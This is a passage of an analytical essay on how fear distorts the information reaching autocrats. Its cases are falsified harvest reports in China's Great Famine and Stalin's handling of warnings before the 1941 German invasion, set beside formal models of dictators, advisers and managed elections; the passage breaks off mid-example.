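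The famine that followed killed more people than any other in history. Estimates range from 16.5 million deaths (Ansley Coale, 1981) through 30 million (Judith Banister, 1987) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010), according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). They vary widely partly because demographers have to infer the number of deaths by estimating how many people would have died in normal years.

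### From record harvests to relief

In November 1957 Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, declared in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, wanted a slower pace. At party conferences in 1958 Mao accused them of "rightist conservatism" until both confessed their mistakes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) recounts that Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan province, lost his post, while the enthusiastic Ke Qingshi rose to the Politburo.

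Officials had good reason to fear being labelled "rightists". The Anti-Rightist Campaign, which began in June 1957, had given nearly half a million people that label, and many of them lost their jobs and went to labour camps. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) reports that government officials made up an average of 60 per cent of the victims in 83 counties whose local histories give a breakdown.

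Mao's campaign for rapid growth, the Great Leap Forward, took about 41 million workers out of farming between 1957 and 1958. The campaign could succeed only if the remaining farmers grew far more grain, and local officials soon reported that they had. On 8 June 1958 officials in Henan claimed a wheat yield equivalent to about 15 tonnes a hectare. By the end of the month a claim from Hebei was more than twice as high, and in September officials in Guangdong claimed about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare. The true national average for grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes a hectare. People called making such claims "launching sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

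Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 harvest figures that 22 provinces reported to Beijing with figures corrected later. Every province exaggerated. Jilin overstated its harvest the least, by 13.4 per cent, while Sichuan overstated its harvest by 100 per cent and Shandong by 307.8 per cent. Together the provinces claimed about 417 million tonnes but had harvested about 186 million.

Shandong's exaggeration could have built up from smaller ones at each level of the hierarchy. If five levels each add about 32 per cent, the final figure is four times the true one (1.32⁵ ≈ 4). Nobody recorded how much each level added, and the sputnik harvest claims suggest that some exaggeration was already enormous at the lowest level.

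Leaders in Beijing discounted the harvest reports they received, but not by enough. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that after allowing for exaggeration he estimated the national harvest at 425 million tonnes, and at 375 million in the worst case. A later recalculation put it at 200 million, which makes even Tan's worst case 88 per cent too high.

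These figures mattered because of a change in how the state collected grain. From 1955 to 1957 it had fixed each area's deliveries for three years on the basis of past yields. From 1958 it based them on the estimated harvest, so officials who invented grain had to deliver some of it. Between 1957 and 1959 the amount the state took rose by 40 per cent while output fell by 13 per cent. Mao and his colleagues, meanwhile, worried about what to do with the surplus. He proposed planting less, and the area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. Exports rose too:

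| Year | Net grain exports (million tonnes) | Excess deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.9 | – |
| 1958 | 2.7 | about 1 |
| 1959 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | −4.5 (net imports) | 2.1 |

The death figures are Fan and colleagues' own, and their total is near the bottom of the usual range. The net grain exports of 1959 and 1960 would have fed about 20 million people for both years at 165 kilograms per person a year, the official minimum ration for city-dwellers who did little physical work. The country's granaries still held 16.5 million tonnes in 1960. In *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li use county records and find that higher exports substantially raised death rates.

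Hunger then reduced the following harvest. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) estimates that excessive procurement caused 51.7 per cent of the collapse in grain output, because underfed peasants could not work as hard. It attributes another 28.6 per cent to moving labour and other resources out of farming, and 16.2 per cent to bad weather. According to ChinaFile's *The Worst Man-Made Catastrophe, Ever*, official Chinese histories attribute the famine to natural calamities, the withdrawal of Soviet aid, and the party's own "Left" errors and boastfulness.

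When villages could not deliver grain that existed only in false reports, officials accused farmers of hiding it. Searchers ransacked homes and cut off rations. In Shizhu county, Sichuan, they beat and tortured local party secretaries and accountants to make them find the grain, who then went home and did the same to villagers. Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of party documents, *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, describes this case and another in Hunan, where investigators found that the violence grew worse at each level down.

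For a few months in 1959 Mao seemed to want the truth. In April, in his *Intra Party Correspondence* (1959), he told officials at every level to base production targets on what was practical and ignore instructions from above. Around the end of June Mao (1959) proposed a book about people who had made no false reports during the Leap. In July, during a meeting of party leaders at Lushan, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticising the Leap's excesses and the false harvest figures, though he did not mention famine. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), Mao advised comrades who wanted to hear only good things to listen to bad ones too. But he circulated Peng's letter (1959) among the leadership, and Peng lost all his posts.

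The campaign that followed labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists. It emerged in 1961 that 70 per cent of them had been labelled wrongly. Local officials saw what had happened to Peng and went on reporting high yields. Some local authorities also intercepted letters to Mao, the Central Committee or provincial leaders, and Bernstein counts six such cases in the documents. One county secretary in Guizhou had the police withhold 100 letters, including one to Mao from a propaganda official who described mass starvation. The official was publicly humiliated and sent to hard labour. In Shizhu some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

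Hunger and violence killed about a million people in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, or 14 per cent of its population. Its leaders tried to hide the famine and stopped refugees from leaving. When a report on Xinyang reached Mao in October 1960, he blamed lower officials and ordered investigations. He sent colleagues to the provinces and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Early in 1961 Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home area in Hunan. The central government then cut grain procurement, sent millions of workers back to the land and imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain.

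### What Beijing knew and what the provinces knew

Fan and colleagues cannot directly observe what officials knew in 1959, so they infer it from what the officials did with grain, a method they call "revealed knowledge". The method works because different people controlled different parts of the grain supply.

The state had been the only legal buyer of grain since 1953. It sent some of the grain to cities, other provinces and other countries, and sold the rest back to peasants who were short of food, for instance because they grew cotton or had lost a crop. Beijing decided how much each province had to send out or would receive. But from 1958, provincial leaders decided how much to sell back within their own provinces, and they could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing.

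One way to test whether leaders knew about the famine is to look at what they did with grain. Beijing would presumably have taken less from a province it knew was starving, and provincial leaders who knew would have sold more back to the villages. The test assumes that both were willing and able to help, and some history supports this. After the floods of 1954, Hubei received 450,000 tonnes of grain from elsewhere, although it had sent out 370,000 the year before.

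Fan and colleagues compared provinces in each year from 1954 to 1966, measuring both flows against each province's average for 1955 to 1957. They used output figures that the authorities corrected after the famine, and controlled for population, urbanisation, rainfall, the amount of grain procured and lasting differences between provinces. The table gives their estimates of what happened when one province's harvest fell 100 tonnes further than another's.

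| Year | Change in grain sent out (tonnes) | Change in grain sold back to villages (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3* | +13 |
| 1959 | +4* | +15 |
| 1960 | −4* | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

\* Could be due to chance.

Before the Leap, provinces with bad harvests sent out less grain and sold more back to rural areas. In 1959 and 1960 they still sold more back, but Beijing gave them no measurable relief until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that the provinces knew about the shortage roughly two years before Beijing did.

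They repeated the test with three measures of deaths: official death rates, the number of people born in each year who were still alive in 1990, and a 1988 survey in which women recalled children they had lost. On all three, the provinces with more deaths in 1959 sent out more grain, and transfers in the worst-hit provinces did not fall before 1961. The amount of grain sold back rose clearly with deaths in 1959 on the survey and birth measures, but its link with official death rates was weak and could be due to chance once they allowed for the share of party members in each province.

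The memoirs of Xue Muqiao, who directed the national statistics bureau, also suggest that accurate information existed below the centre. Xue recalled advising provincial bureaus to report whatever farm statistics would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

The gap has other possible explanations. Provinces had sold grain back after poor harvests for years, and the response in 1959 was smaller than in 1954 or 1956. The response is good evidence that provincial leaders knew about bad harvests, but they may not have known how many people were dying. The test also doesn't show who below them knew what, because it compares only the provinces with Beijing.

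The lack of relief from Beijing is even harder to interpret. The rules that gave provinces control over sales to villages in 1958 also based the grain they owed Beijing on 1957 levels. Beijing might have held provinces to those amounts out of inertia, or it might have known about the hunger and put exports and cities first. The finding that provinces with higher death rates sent out more grain does not show which explanation is right, because taking the grain away could itself have caused the deaths.

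The cut in sown land is better evidence that the leadership falsely believed grain was plentiful. A government that did not care whether peasants starved would still have wanted grain for its cities and exports, so it had no obvious reason to plant less unless it thought it had plenty. But Mao proposed the cut in 1958, so it is evidence of what he believed after that year's reports and much weaker evidence of what he believed in 1960.

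### Famine without lying

Meng and colleagues argue that the procurement system could have caused a famine even if every report had been honest. They calculate that, after the state took its share, the countryside as a whole still had almost three times the food needed to prevent mass deaths. The famine therefore depended on which villages kept the food. They find that death rates were higher in places that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years.

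Their explanation is that the state took a larger share from more productive areas, and that it set the amounts in advance and could not easily change them. An invented example shows how this can starve the people who grow the most food, even if nobody lies. Suppose a fertile county expects to harvest 400 kilograms a head and a poor one 250. The state plans to leave each with 220, so it demands 180 from the fertile county and 30 from the poor one. If both harvests fall by a fifth, to 320 and 200, and the demands stay the same, the fertile county keeps 140 kilograms a head and the poor one 170. Only the fertile county is now below the minimum ration of 165.

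Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They estimated harvests from weather, soil, land and population rather than rely on the Leap's false statistics. Their results also held when they measured the famine by the number of survivors in each age group.

Fan and colleagues reply that the system had not been so rigid before. From 1954 to 1958, a province whose harvest fell by 100 tonnes typically delivered 24 to 31 tonnes less. In 1959 and 1960 this relationship disappeared, and in 1961 it returned. They take this to suggest that Beijing could adjust its demands when it knew about a shortage. But these are simple comparisons, and output fell much more in 1959 than in earlier years, so a system that could handle ordinary shortages might have failed even if Beijing had known about this one. Meng and colleagues themselves attribute the rigidity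 partly to poor communication and political tension, so the two explanations overlap.

Transport also mattered, because the trade ministry told officials to collect grain only where moving it would cost no more than half its value. History Today's *Famine Within Reach* reports the historian Anthony Garnaut's finding that this made death rates disproportionately high near railways and canals. A village near a railway could therefore be in more danger than a remote one whose leaders were equally honest.

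### Fear, promotion and impossible targets

To test whether fear led officials to lie, a study by He and Wu compared about 1,400 counties in which the Anti-Rightist Campaign had claimed different numbers of victims. It found that officials in counties with more victims were more likely to announce record yields in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and more likely to leave villagers with less than 165 kilograms of grain per person.

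A county with 226 victims was 11 percentage points more likely to fall below that level than one with 55. He and Wu estimate that the same difference in victims raised the death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per thousand. Two earlier campaigns of repression, which had nothing to do with grain policy, had no such effect. This makes it less likely that the results reflect some counties being more brutal in general.

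He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the front in the civil war of the 1940s. The Communists took the southern counties later and purged more people there in 1957 and 1958. Death rates in 1960 were about 22 per cent higher in the southern counties. But these counties may also have kept more officials from the defeated Nationalist government, who might have behaved differently for reasons other than the purge.

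The normal death rate was 10 to 13 per thousand, and He and Wu report 28 for 1960, so two extra deaths per thousand are a small part of the rise. But officials in every county knew about the purge. A comparison between counties can detect only the effect of having more victims nearby, so it misses the effect of any fear that officials shared across the country.

Other researchers put more weight on ambition. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with those whose leaders were only alternates, who had more to gain from promotion. They reported that alternates took about 3 per cent more grain and that political rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. In 2023, however, the editors of the *American Political Science Review*, which had published the article, warned that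 it might contain errors that made its core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea by comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the cutoff for full membership. He found a difference three times as large as the average one. Promotion remains a plausible motive, but the 16.83 per cent figure cannot be relied on.

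From 1958, Beijing also set impossible yield targets for most counties, based on their location. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a boundary could therefore have similar land but different targets. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2022) used these differences to estimate the targets' effects. They estimated that a target one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical difference between counties, led to more procurement and raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand.

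This is a much larger effect than He and Wu found for the purge. It also means that some of the unrealistic figures came from Beijing. Officials who received an absurd target might claim to have met it and then have to deliver the grain, which involves filtering, or their superiors might base the deliveries directly on the target, which does not.

The targets also help explain why officials overstated harvests rather than understating them. Like Prendergast's yes men, they had reason to report what their superior already believed. Fan and colleagues suggest that Mao did not discount the reports enough because he wanted them to be true.

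### The warnings Mao had

The political scientist Thomas Bernstein argues in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) that Mao knew enough to act differently. In late 1958, Mao condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest. He recognised that this had caused epidemics, starvation and deaths, and that pressure on officials to avoid looking rightist was a major cause. Yet after Lushan he revived the same policies with an even harsher campaign. Bernstein calls this wilful, because Mao should have known that the result would be at least as bad.

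Party documents that Bernstein later reviewed show that some warnings came early. In April 1958 the Central Committee's office circulated a summary of telephone reports of severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions. According to the summary, 1.3 million people in Anhui had no food and 150,000 in Shandong had fled their villages. In October Mao was worried by news that 40,000 people had starved to death in Yunnan, and in the spring of 1959 he was worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation.

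Mao could also sound indifferent. At a meeting in Shanghai in March 1959, he said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain. He also said that when there was too little food, it was "better to let half the people die" so that the others could eat their fill. Some scholars take this as evidence that he accepted mass death. Bernstein thinks it was hyperbole, because Mao showed concern on other occasions, but believes such words encouraged subordinates to press peasants harder. Historians still argue over the talk. The Wilson Center's *Mao Zedong's Interjections at the March 26, 1959, Meeting in Shanghai* (1959) preserves another version of it.

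Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao knowingly let millions die. Peasants were the party's main supporters, Mao knew that famines had helped bring down dynasties, and he reversed most of his policies once the scale of the disaster was clear. The famine weakened him politically, as party members criticised him at a large meeting in 1962 and Liu pushed him aside for a time, but this doesn't show that he foresaw the danger to himself. According to Bernstein, Mao again expressed concern about abnormal deaths in the spring of 1960, months before the Xinyang report, but didn't apply enough pressure to stop them.

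Mao could have known that people were starving without knowing how many, or how little grain there was. Someone who believes the country has 375 million tonnes of grain will blame hunger in one province on poor distribution or a bad local official. In 1958 and early 1959, false harvest figures could make true reports of hunger seem less serious than they were. That excuse is much weaker after Lushan, because by then Mao had condemned false reporting himself and had read Peng's criticism of it. He responded by making it more dangerous for officials to report honestly.

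### How much filtering explains

Nobody has measured the share of deaths that false reports caused, and adding up the estimates for other causes will not give it, because they overlap. A death in a fertile county whose frightened leader had invented a harvest to meet Beijing's target could count towards the effects of rigid procurement, purges and extreme targets.

According to He and Wu, Kasahara and Li estimate that there would have been 27 per cent fewer excess deaths in 1960 if the state had kept its 1957 procurement policy. The policy became harsher partly because of inflated harvest reports and partly because Mao demanded rapid industrialisation. If this rough estimate is right, false reports probably caused less than 27 per cent of that year's excess deaths through the change in procurement policy. False reports could also have caused deaths by encouraging exports, reducing the area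 sown and delaying relief.

Filtering best explains the decisions of late 1958 and early 1959, when the central government planted less and exported more because false reports led it to believe it had a surplus. It explains the lack of relief in 1960 less well, because Mao had already received several warnings and punished the most prominent critic of the figures. Local leaders were also partly responsible. Bramall (2011) uses county data in *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* to argue against placing the blame squarely on Mao and the central leadership, although he accepts that their zealotry contributed significantly to the deaths.

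A few local officials did tell Beijing about grain shortages in 1959. Fan and colleagues write that the centre showed concern but asked them to find solutions themselves. Several months later the same officials reported that the problem was under control, although the famine had grown worse. Their first request had brought no help, and asking again was riskier after Lushan.

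## What a ruler can infer from reports shaped by fear

In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin marked down the harvest that China's provinces had reported, though not by enough. Even a discount that corrected the national total would have misstated the harvests of individual provinces. Together the provinces claimed 2.24 times what they had harvested, so dividing every claim by 2.24 would have given the true total. But it would have understated the harvest by half in Jilin, which exaggerated least, and overstated it by 82 per cent in Shandong, which exaggerated most. An official who used those figures to move grain would have sent it to the wrong province.

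A governor can subtract a bias if he knows its size and it is the same everywhere, but he has more trouble when the bias depends on the true figure. Suppose the railway ministry wants 1,000 working engines and its depots hide 80 per cent of any shortfall. If 800 engines run, they report 960, and if 600 run, they report 920. If the ministry knows this habit, it can find the true shortfall by multiplying the reported one by five. But this also turns a miscount of 10 engines in the reported total into an error of 50. If the depots hide 95 per cent, the same miscount becomes an error of 200. If they hide the whole shortfall, they report 1,000 however many engines run, and the ministry cannot work out the true number from the reports.

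The bias can also grow. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2023) models a dictator who follows a plan and corrects part of any gap his advisers report, while random shocks such as bad weather push the country off course. The advisers deceive him more as the country's difficulties mount, and they never go back to reporting truthfully. An adviser who suddenly told the truth would appear to have let things collapse overnight, and the dictator would dismiss him for incompetence or worse. In the model, control works for a few months to a year. The country then deteriorates over many years, while the dictator believes his government is doing a reasonable but imperfect job.

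If advisers do behave like this, a discount based on last year's exaggeration will be too small this year. Putkaradze's dictator does not discount reports, though, so the model cannot show how well a more suspicious one would do. Its bleak result also depends on the assumption that deception never shrinks. Putkaradze acknowledges that when results are close to plan, a careful adviser could hide a correction among ordinary fluctuations, which makes the system more stable. He matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, which is a weak test because it covers one country and thirteen years.

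### Wintrobe's dilemma and Kuran's surprise

Rulers find applause particularly hard to discount. Wintrobe (1998), in the chapter "The Dictator's Dilemma", gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, the Greek cities with music contests regularly sent Nero every prize for the lyre. Their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded loudly, and he decided that only the Greeks were worthy of his efforts. The cities would have sent the same prizes to an emperor who played badly, so Nero could not learn from the prizes how well he played.

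This ignorance creates the dictator's dilemma. Gehlbach and colleagues quote Wintrobe as saying that the greater a dictator's power, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid". Wintrobe (2001) later argued that because of this insecurity, a dictator finds that repression alone is not enough.

Timur Kuran's work on preference falsification suggests that a ruler may be unable to learn how secure he is even from people willing to tell him what they think. In Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, people hide their dislike of the government as long as the opposition looks weak. An otherwise insignificant event can make the opposition look slightly stronger, which brings a few more people into the open, and they encourage others. Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that people dislike falsifying their preferences, some more than others.

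This makes revolts hard to predict. Suppose 100 workers all dislike their ruler. The first will jeer whatever the others do, the second and third will each jeer once two others have started, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the last, who waits for 99. The first worker jeers and nobody joins him. But if the second worker has had a bad week and needs only one other person to have started, he joins the first, the third joins them, then the fourth, and soon all 100 are jeering. In both cases, a secret poll would have found that all 100 disliked the ruler.

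To predict the revolt, the ruler would have to know how many others would have to revolt before each worker joined, and the workers may not know this about themselves. Kuran applied the argument to the revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never*. He wrote that East Europeans who suppressed their dislike of their governments "misled everyone, including themselves" about whether an uprising could succeed.

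### When an ignorant ruler is safe

Gehlbach and colleagues doubt that an ignorant ruler must be an insecure one. Their model builds on the earlier example of the 100 rulers, who could learn less from cheering the more repressive their regimes were. In general, let *p* be a ruler's prior belief that he is popular, and *q* the probability that people cheer an unpopular ruler, which rises with repression. A ruler who hears cheering should then believe that he is popular with probability

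*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The ruler and an opposition that heard the same cheering both act on this belief. The ruler first decides whether to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition then decides whether to challenge him. He loses power only if he is unpopular, has not mobilised and faces a challenge. Mobilising costs him less in a more repressive regime, where the forces are already on the payroll.

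Some invented figures illustrate the model. Suppose that *p* is 0.4, as before, and that the opposition gives up the equivalent of a fifth of the value of power when it mounts a challenge, so it acts only if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the ruler is unpopular. Suppose also that the ruler gives up the equivalent of 90 per cent of the value of power when mobilising in a mild regime, 50 per cent in a moderate one and 10 per cent in a harsh one.

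| Regime | *q* | Belief after cheering | What happens after cheering | Overall chance of survival | Average value of power after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 87% | Neither side acts | 100% | 51% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 57% | The ruler does not mobilise and the opposition challenges him | 70% | 55% |
| Harsh | 0.9 | 43% | The ruler mobilises and the opposition stays at home | 100% | 90% |

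In the mild regime the ruler faces no dilemma, because the cheering convinces the opposition to stay at home. Some of these rulers are unpopular and survive because the opposition is mistaken too. In the moderate regime the cheering no longer convinces the opposition. The ruler can mobilise and keep half the value of power, or do nothing and keep all of it with a probability of 57 per cent, so he does nothing. If he turns out to be unpopular, he falls, as Ceauşescu did. Gehlbach and colleagues call this an error of omission. In the harsh regime the ruler gives up so little by mobilising that he always does it. He then risks an error of commission, since 43 per cent of the time he is popular and faces no threat.

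If people jeer instead, everyone knows that the ruler is unpopular. He then mobilises, however much of the value of power he must give up to do so, and survives. He keeps little of that value in the mild regime, because people jeer often and he has few forces ready.

Wintrobe is right that moving from mild to moderate repression leaves a ruler both more ignorant and less secure, but he is wrong about harsher repression. The harsh ruler knows the least about his popularity, but he is as safe as the mild ruler and far better off than either the mild or the moderate one. He doesn't need to know whether the cheering is sincere, because he can act as though it never is. The added danger of moderate repression disappears if a ruler is likely enough to be popular in the first place.

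This correction depends on security forces that always obey and always win. Gehlbach and colleagues mention other research in which a greater threat to a ruler forces him to pay his agents more, until his own threats of repression may stop being credible. Soldiers and policemen can also falsify their preferences, and a ruler who is unsure whether his troops will shoot faces Wintrobe's dilemma again, this time about the army rather than the crowd.

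### Managed elections

The moderate ruler's trouble is that he cannot convince the opposition that he is popular even when he is. Gehlbach and colleagues show that a partly rigged election can help. If he rigs it so that he always wins, the opposition learns nothing from his victory. If the election is fair, he always loses when he is unpopular. He does best with an election that he always wins if he is popular and sometimes wins if he is not. Writing *k* for the cost of a challenge as a share of the value of power, the second probability should be

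[*k* / (1 − *k*)] × [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 / *q*).

With the numbers above, an unpopular ruler in the moderate regime should win one time in three. The opposition then puts the probability that a winning ruler is popular at 80 per cent, which is just enough to keep it at home. The ruler's overall chance of survival rises from 70 to 80 per cent. The more repressive the regime, the less he can rig the election, because nobody trusts the cheering and the result has to be convincing enough to make up for it.

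The ruler has to limit his cheating in advance, for instance by admitting election monitors or letting some real opponents stand. Otherwise he would rig the result completely whenever he expected to lose. If he loses, he learns the truth too late to mobilise. Gehlbach and colleagues give Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile as examples of rulers who had to step down after losing such votes.

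Elections of this kind do not necessarily make a regime less repressive. Suppose that the cost of mobilising falls steadily as *q* rises, and that the ruler can choose any level of repression up to *q* = 0.5. Without elections he does best at about 0.17, the highest level at which the opposition still trusts the cheering. With elections he chooses 0.5, because a victory can restore the credibility that repression destroys. If the limit were 0.6, he would choose 0.6 without elections and 0.5 with them. The same elections can therefore increase or reduce repression, depending on how much of it the ruler is able to impose.

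### Knowing enough to survive and enough to govern

In 2022 an early summary by Gehlbach and colleagues described Wintrobe's dictator as lacking the information he needs both to govern and to hold on to power. The later model deals only with holding on to power. A ruler who mobilises against every possible revolt can do without knowing his popularity, but his soldiers can't tell him how many locomotives work or how much grain is in Shandong. The soldiers may even prolong his ignorance. In the control loop, a ruler should eventually notice the results of his bad decisions, and a revolt is one way he might. If he can easily prevent revolts, he can go on making the same mistakes.

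Much of the information secret police collect is the kind a ruler needs to survive. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of recent research, Talgatova (2026) describes surveillance as a way to spot emerging threats, choose targets for repression, adjust propaganda and anticipate disloyalty among the elite. None of these tasks requires anyone to find out whether a policy works. A ruler could therefore know a great deal about his enemies at home and still misjudge the state of his railways or the intentions of an enemy abroad.

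### Stalin before June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops and destroyed much of the air force on the ground. *What Stalin Knew* (Steury, 2006), a review of a book by the former CIA officer David Murphy, cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings that Stalin received in 1940 and 1941. Bad news had therefore reached Stalin many times, even though he ruled one of the most frightening regimes in history.

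Fear certainly affected some of the reports. Ivan Proskurov, who headed military intelligence until July 1940, insisted on telling Stalin the truth, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that contradicted Stalin's views, and prospered. *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism* (Bar-Joseph, 2018) quotes Golikov's 1965 admission: "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." Golikov had good reason by then to blame Stalin, who was dead, but his conduct as intelligence chief supports what he said.

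According to an unsigned account on the website Weapons and Warfare, Golikov estimated on the eve of the invasion that Germany had 120 to 122 divisions in the east, about as many as he thought were facing Britain, when it actually had 154. Fear may have led him to choose that estimate, but he may also have made an honest mistake.

Other warnings reached Stalin without passing through Golikov. Agents of Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the secret police, reported on the German plans up to the attack. From May the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the general staff, Georgy Zhukov, pressed for measures to meet the threat. According to Roberts (2018), in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, Stalin disliked such reports but did not stop them or insist that they match his views. He also writes that Stalin scrawled an obscenity on one from a source in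 the German air force.

The warnings were also less clear than they look now. Roberts points out that they contradicted one another, that many came from dubious sources, and that the attack did not come on the dates they predicted. According to HistoryNet's review of Murphy's book, Soviet intelligence posts in Eastern Europe passed on some false reports. Steury thinks Murphy wrongly counts some events as warnings, such as German troop movements in July 1940.

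The Germans made the evidence even harder to interpret by spreading the story that Hitler would defeat Britain first and would send Moscow an ultimatum before any attack. Bar-Joseph objects that fear of British trickery cannot explain why Stalin ignored nearly four million enemy soldiers deploying along his border and hundreds of reconnaissance flights over his territory. This argument is strong against the idea that the British had invented the whole threat, but weaker against the ultimatum story, because Hitler would have massed troops on the border whether he meant to invade or to extort concessions.

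British analysts, who had nothing to fear from Stalin, made a similar mistake. In *Roundtable XX-30* (Pons, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of a Stalin biography, the historian Gabriel Gorodetsky writes that British intelligence also took the German build-up for pressure before negotiations and did not fully grasp that war was likely until the end of May. So an honest intelligence service could have misread the evidence in April. Fear and distrust are more useful for explaining why Stalin still misread it in mid-June.

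The calculation used for cheering also shows how distrust makes a warning less informative. Suppose that a ruler sees a 20 per cent chance of invasion this summer. He trusts a spy who would send a warning nine times in ten if an attack were coming and one time in ten if it were not. A warning from this spy should raise his estimate to 69 per cent, and a second from an equally good, independent source should raise it to 95. But if he thinks that foreign agents would plant such warnings nine times in ten even if no attack were coming, his estimate should stay at 20 per cent, even after 87 warnings. A ruler who expects warnings whatever the enemy intends can learn nothing from them, just as Nero could learn nothing from prizes that he would have received however he played.

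Stalin's distrust had some basis, since Britain did want to draw him into the war. When Hitler's deputy, Rudolf Hess, flew to Britain in May 1941 to propose peace, the British spread rumours that he was seeking an alliance against the Soviet Union. Roberts writes that the rumours worked too well, because Stalin then disbelieved Britain's true warnings that Germany was about to attack. Steury adds that once Stalin suspected a conspiracy, he took the slightest ambiguity or ulterior motive as confirmation.

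Haslam (2000), in *Stalin and the German invasion of Russia 1941*, considers the distrust much less rational. He traces it to an ideology in which all capitalist states, democratic or fascist, were equally untrustworthy, and thinks that subordinates who were afraid to question Stalin's assumptions reinforced it. Stalin had also recalled and executed many of his best foreign spies. This left Moscow without contact with its agents in London throughout 1940 and made it harder for him to check his suspicions of Britain, the country he distrusted most.

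Stalin also weighed the risks of mobilising and waiting differently from his generals. He feared that mobilising would provoke the war he wanted to postpone. Waiting seemed to carry little risk, because he and his commanders expected the army to hold the Germans at the frontier and then counter-attack. Roberts thinks that Stalin discounted the importance of the warnings more than he disbelieved them. If so, he might not have mobilised even if he had thought an invasion fairly likely.

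Stalin's distrust and overconfidence probably mattered more than slanted reports. An honest report from Golikov would have added one more warning to several that Stalin was already dismissing. Fear may have done more harm by keeping commanders from pressing Stalin than by distorting the intelligence. Zhukov and Timoshenko could ask for an alert, but they could hardly insist when Stalin refused. Zhukov wrote in his memoirs that if he had deployed the army against orders, he would have ended up in "Beria's basement", meaning in the hands of the secret police chief. Steury concludes that Stalin's intelligence services served him well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them.

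On 21 June Stalin finally approved a directive warning of a possible surprise attack on the 22nd or 23rd, too late for most units to prepare. The troops on the frontier suffered because of the delay, while Stalin stayed in power until his death in 1953.

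## How repression changes who advises the ruler

Soviet military intelligence became less truthful in the summer of 1940 because Golikov replaced Proskurov, not because Proskurov became frightened and changed his reports. A ruler can lose accurate information through the people he appoints, even if no individual becomes less honest.

A ruler who wants to keep power may avoid appointing the ablest advisers, because the people best able to judge a situation are also best placed to betray him. They can tell when he is about to fall and can profit from it. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model this loyalty-competence trade-off in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* and argue that repression increasingly pushes rulers to choose loyalty over competence.

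### The adviser who might be wrong

The ruler in their model is sometimes vulnerable to a challenger, but he doesn't know when. He can take precautions, which are burdensome but always save him, or carry on as usual, which is no burden but gets him overthrown if he is vulnerable. Before deciding, he hires an adviser, who sees a signal of either danger or safety. The signal is correct with probability *θ*, which ranges from 0.5, a coin toss, to 1. The ruler can pick an adviser of any accuracy, but he can't see the reward, *R*, that the adviser would get from the opposition if it won.

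An adviser who sees safety has no reason to lie. If he sees danger and reports it, the ruler takes precautions, survives and pays him a wage, *w*. If he sees danger but says that all is well, the result depends on whether the danger is real. If it is, the ruler falls and the adviser collects *R*. If it isn't, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and imposes a punishment, *π*.

The adviser therefore has to consider how far he trusts his own signal. Suppose that rulers are vulnerable in 20 cases out of 100. An adviser with an accuracy of 0.9 sees danger in 18 of those cases and, mistakenly, in 8 of the other 80. When he sees danger, he can be 69 per cent sure that it is real (18 out of 26). An adviser with an accuracy of 0.6 sees danger in 12 of the 20 dangerous cases and 32 of the 80 safe ones, so he can be only 27 per cent sure (12 out of 44). If *q* is the share of cases in which the ruler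 is vulnerable, an adviser who sees danger betrays him when

*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*)] × (*w* + *π*).

With a wage of 1 and a punishment of 2, the accurate adviser betrays the ruler for any reward above 2.3, while the less accurate one betrays him only for a reward above 9. The less accurate adviser stays loyal because he may well be wrong about the danger, not because he is fonder of the ruler.

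More invented figures show how the ruler chooses between them. Suppose the opposition's reward exceeds 2.3 75% of the time but exceeds 9 only 5% of the time, and precautions reduce the ruler's payoff by 10.

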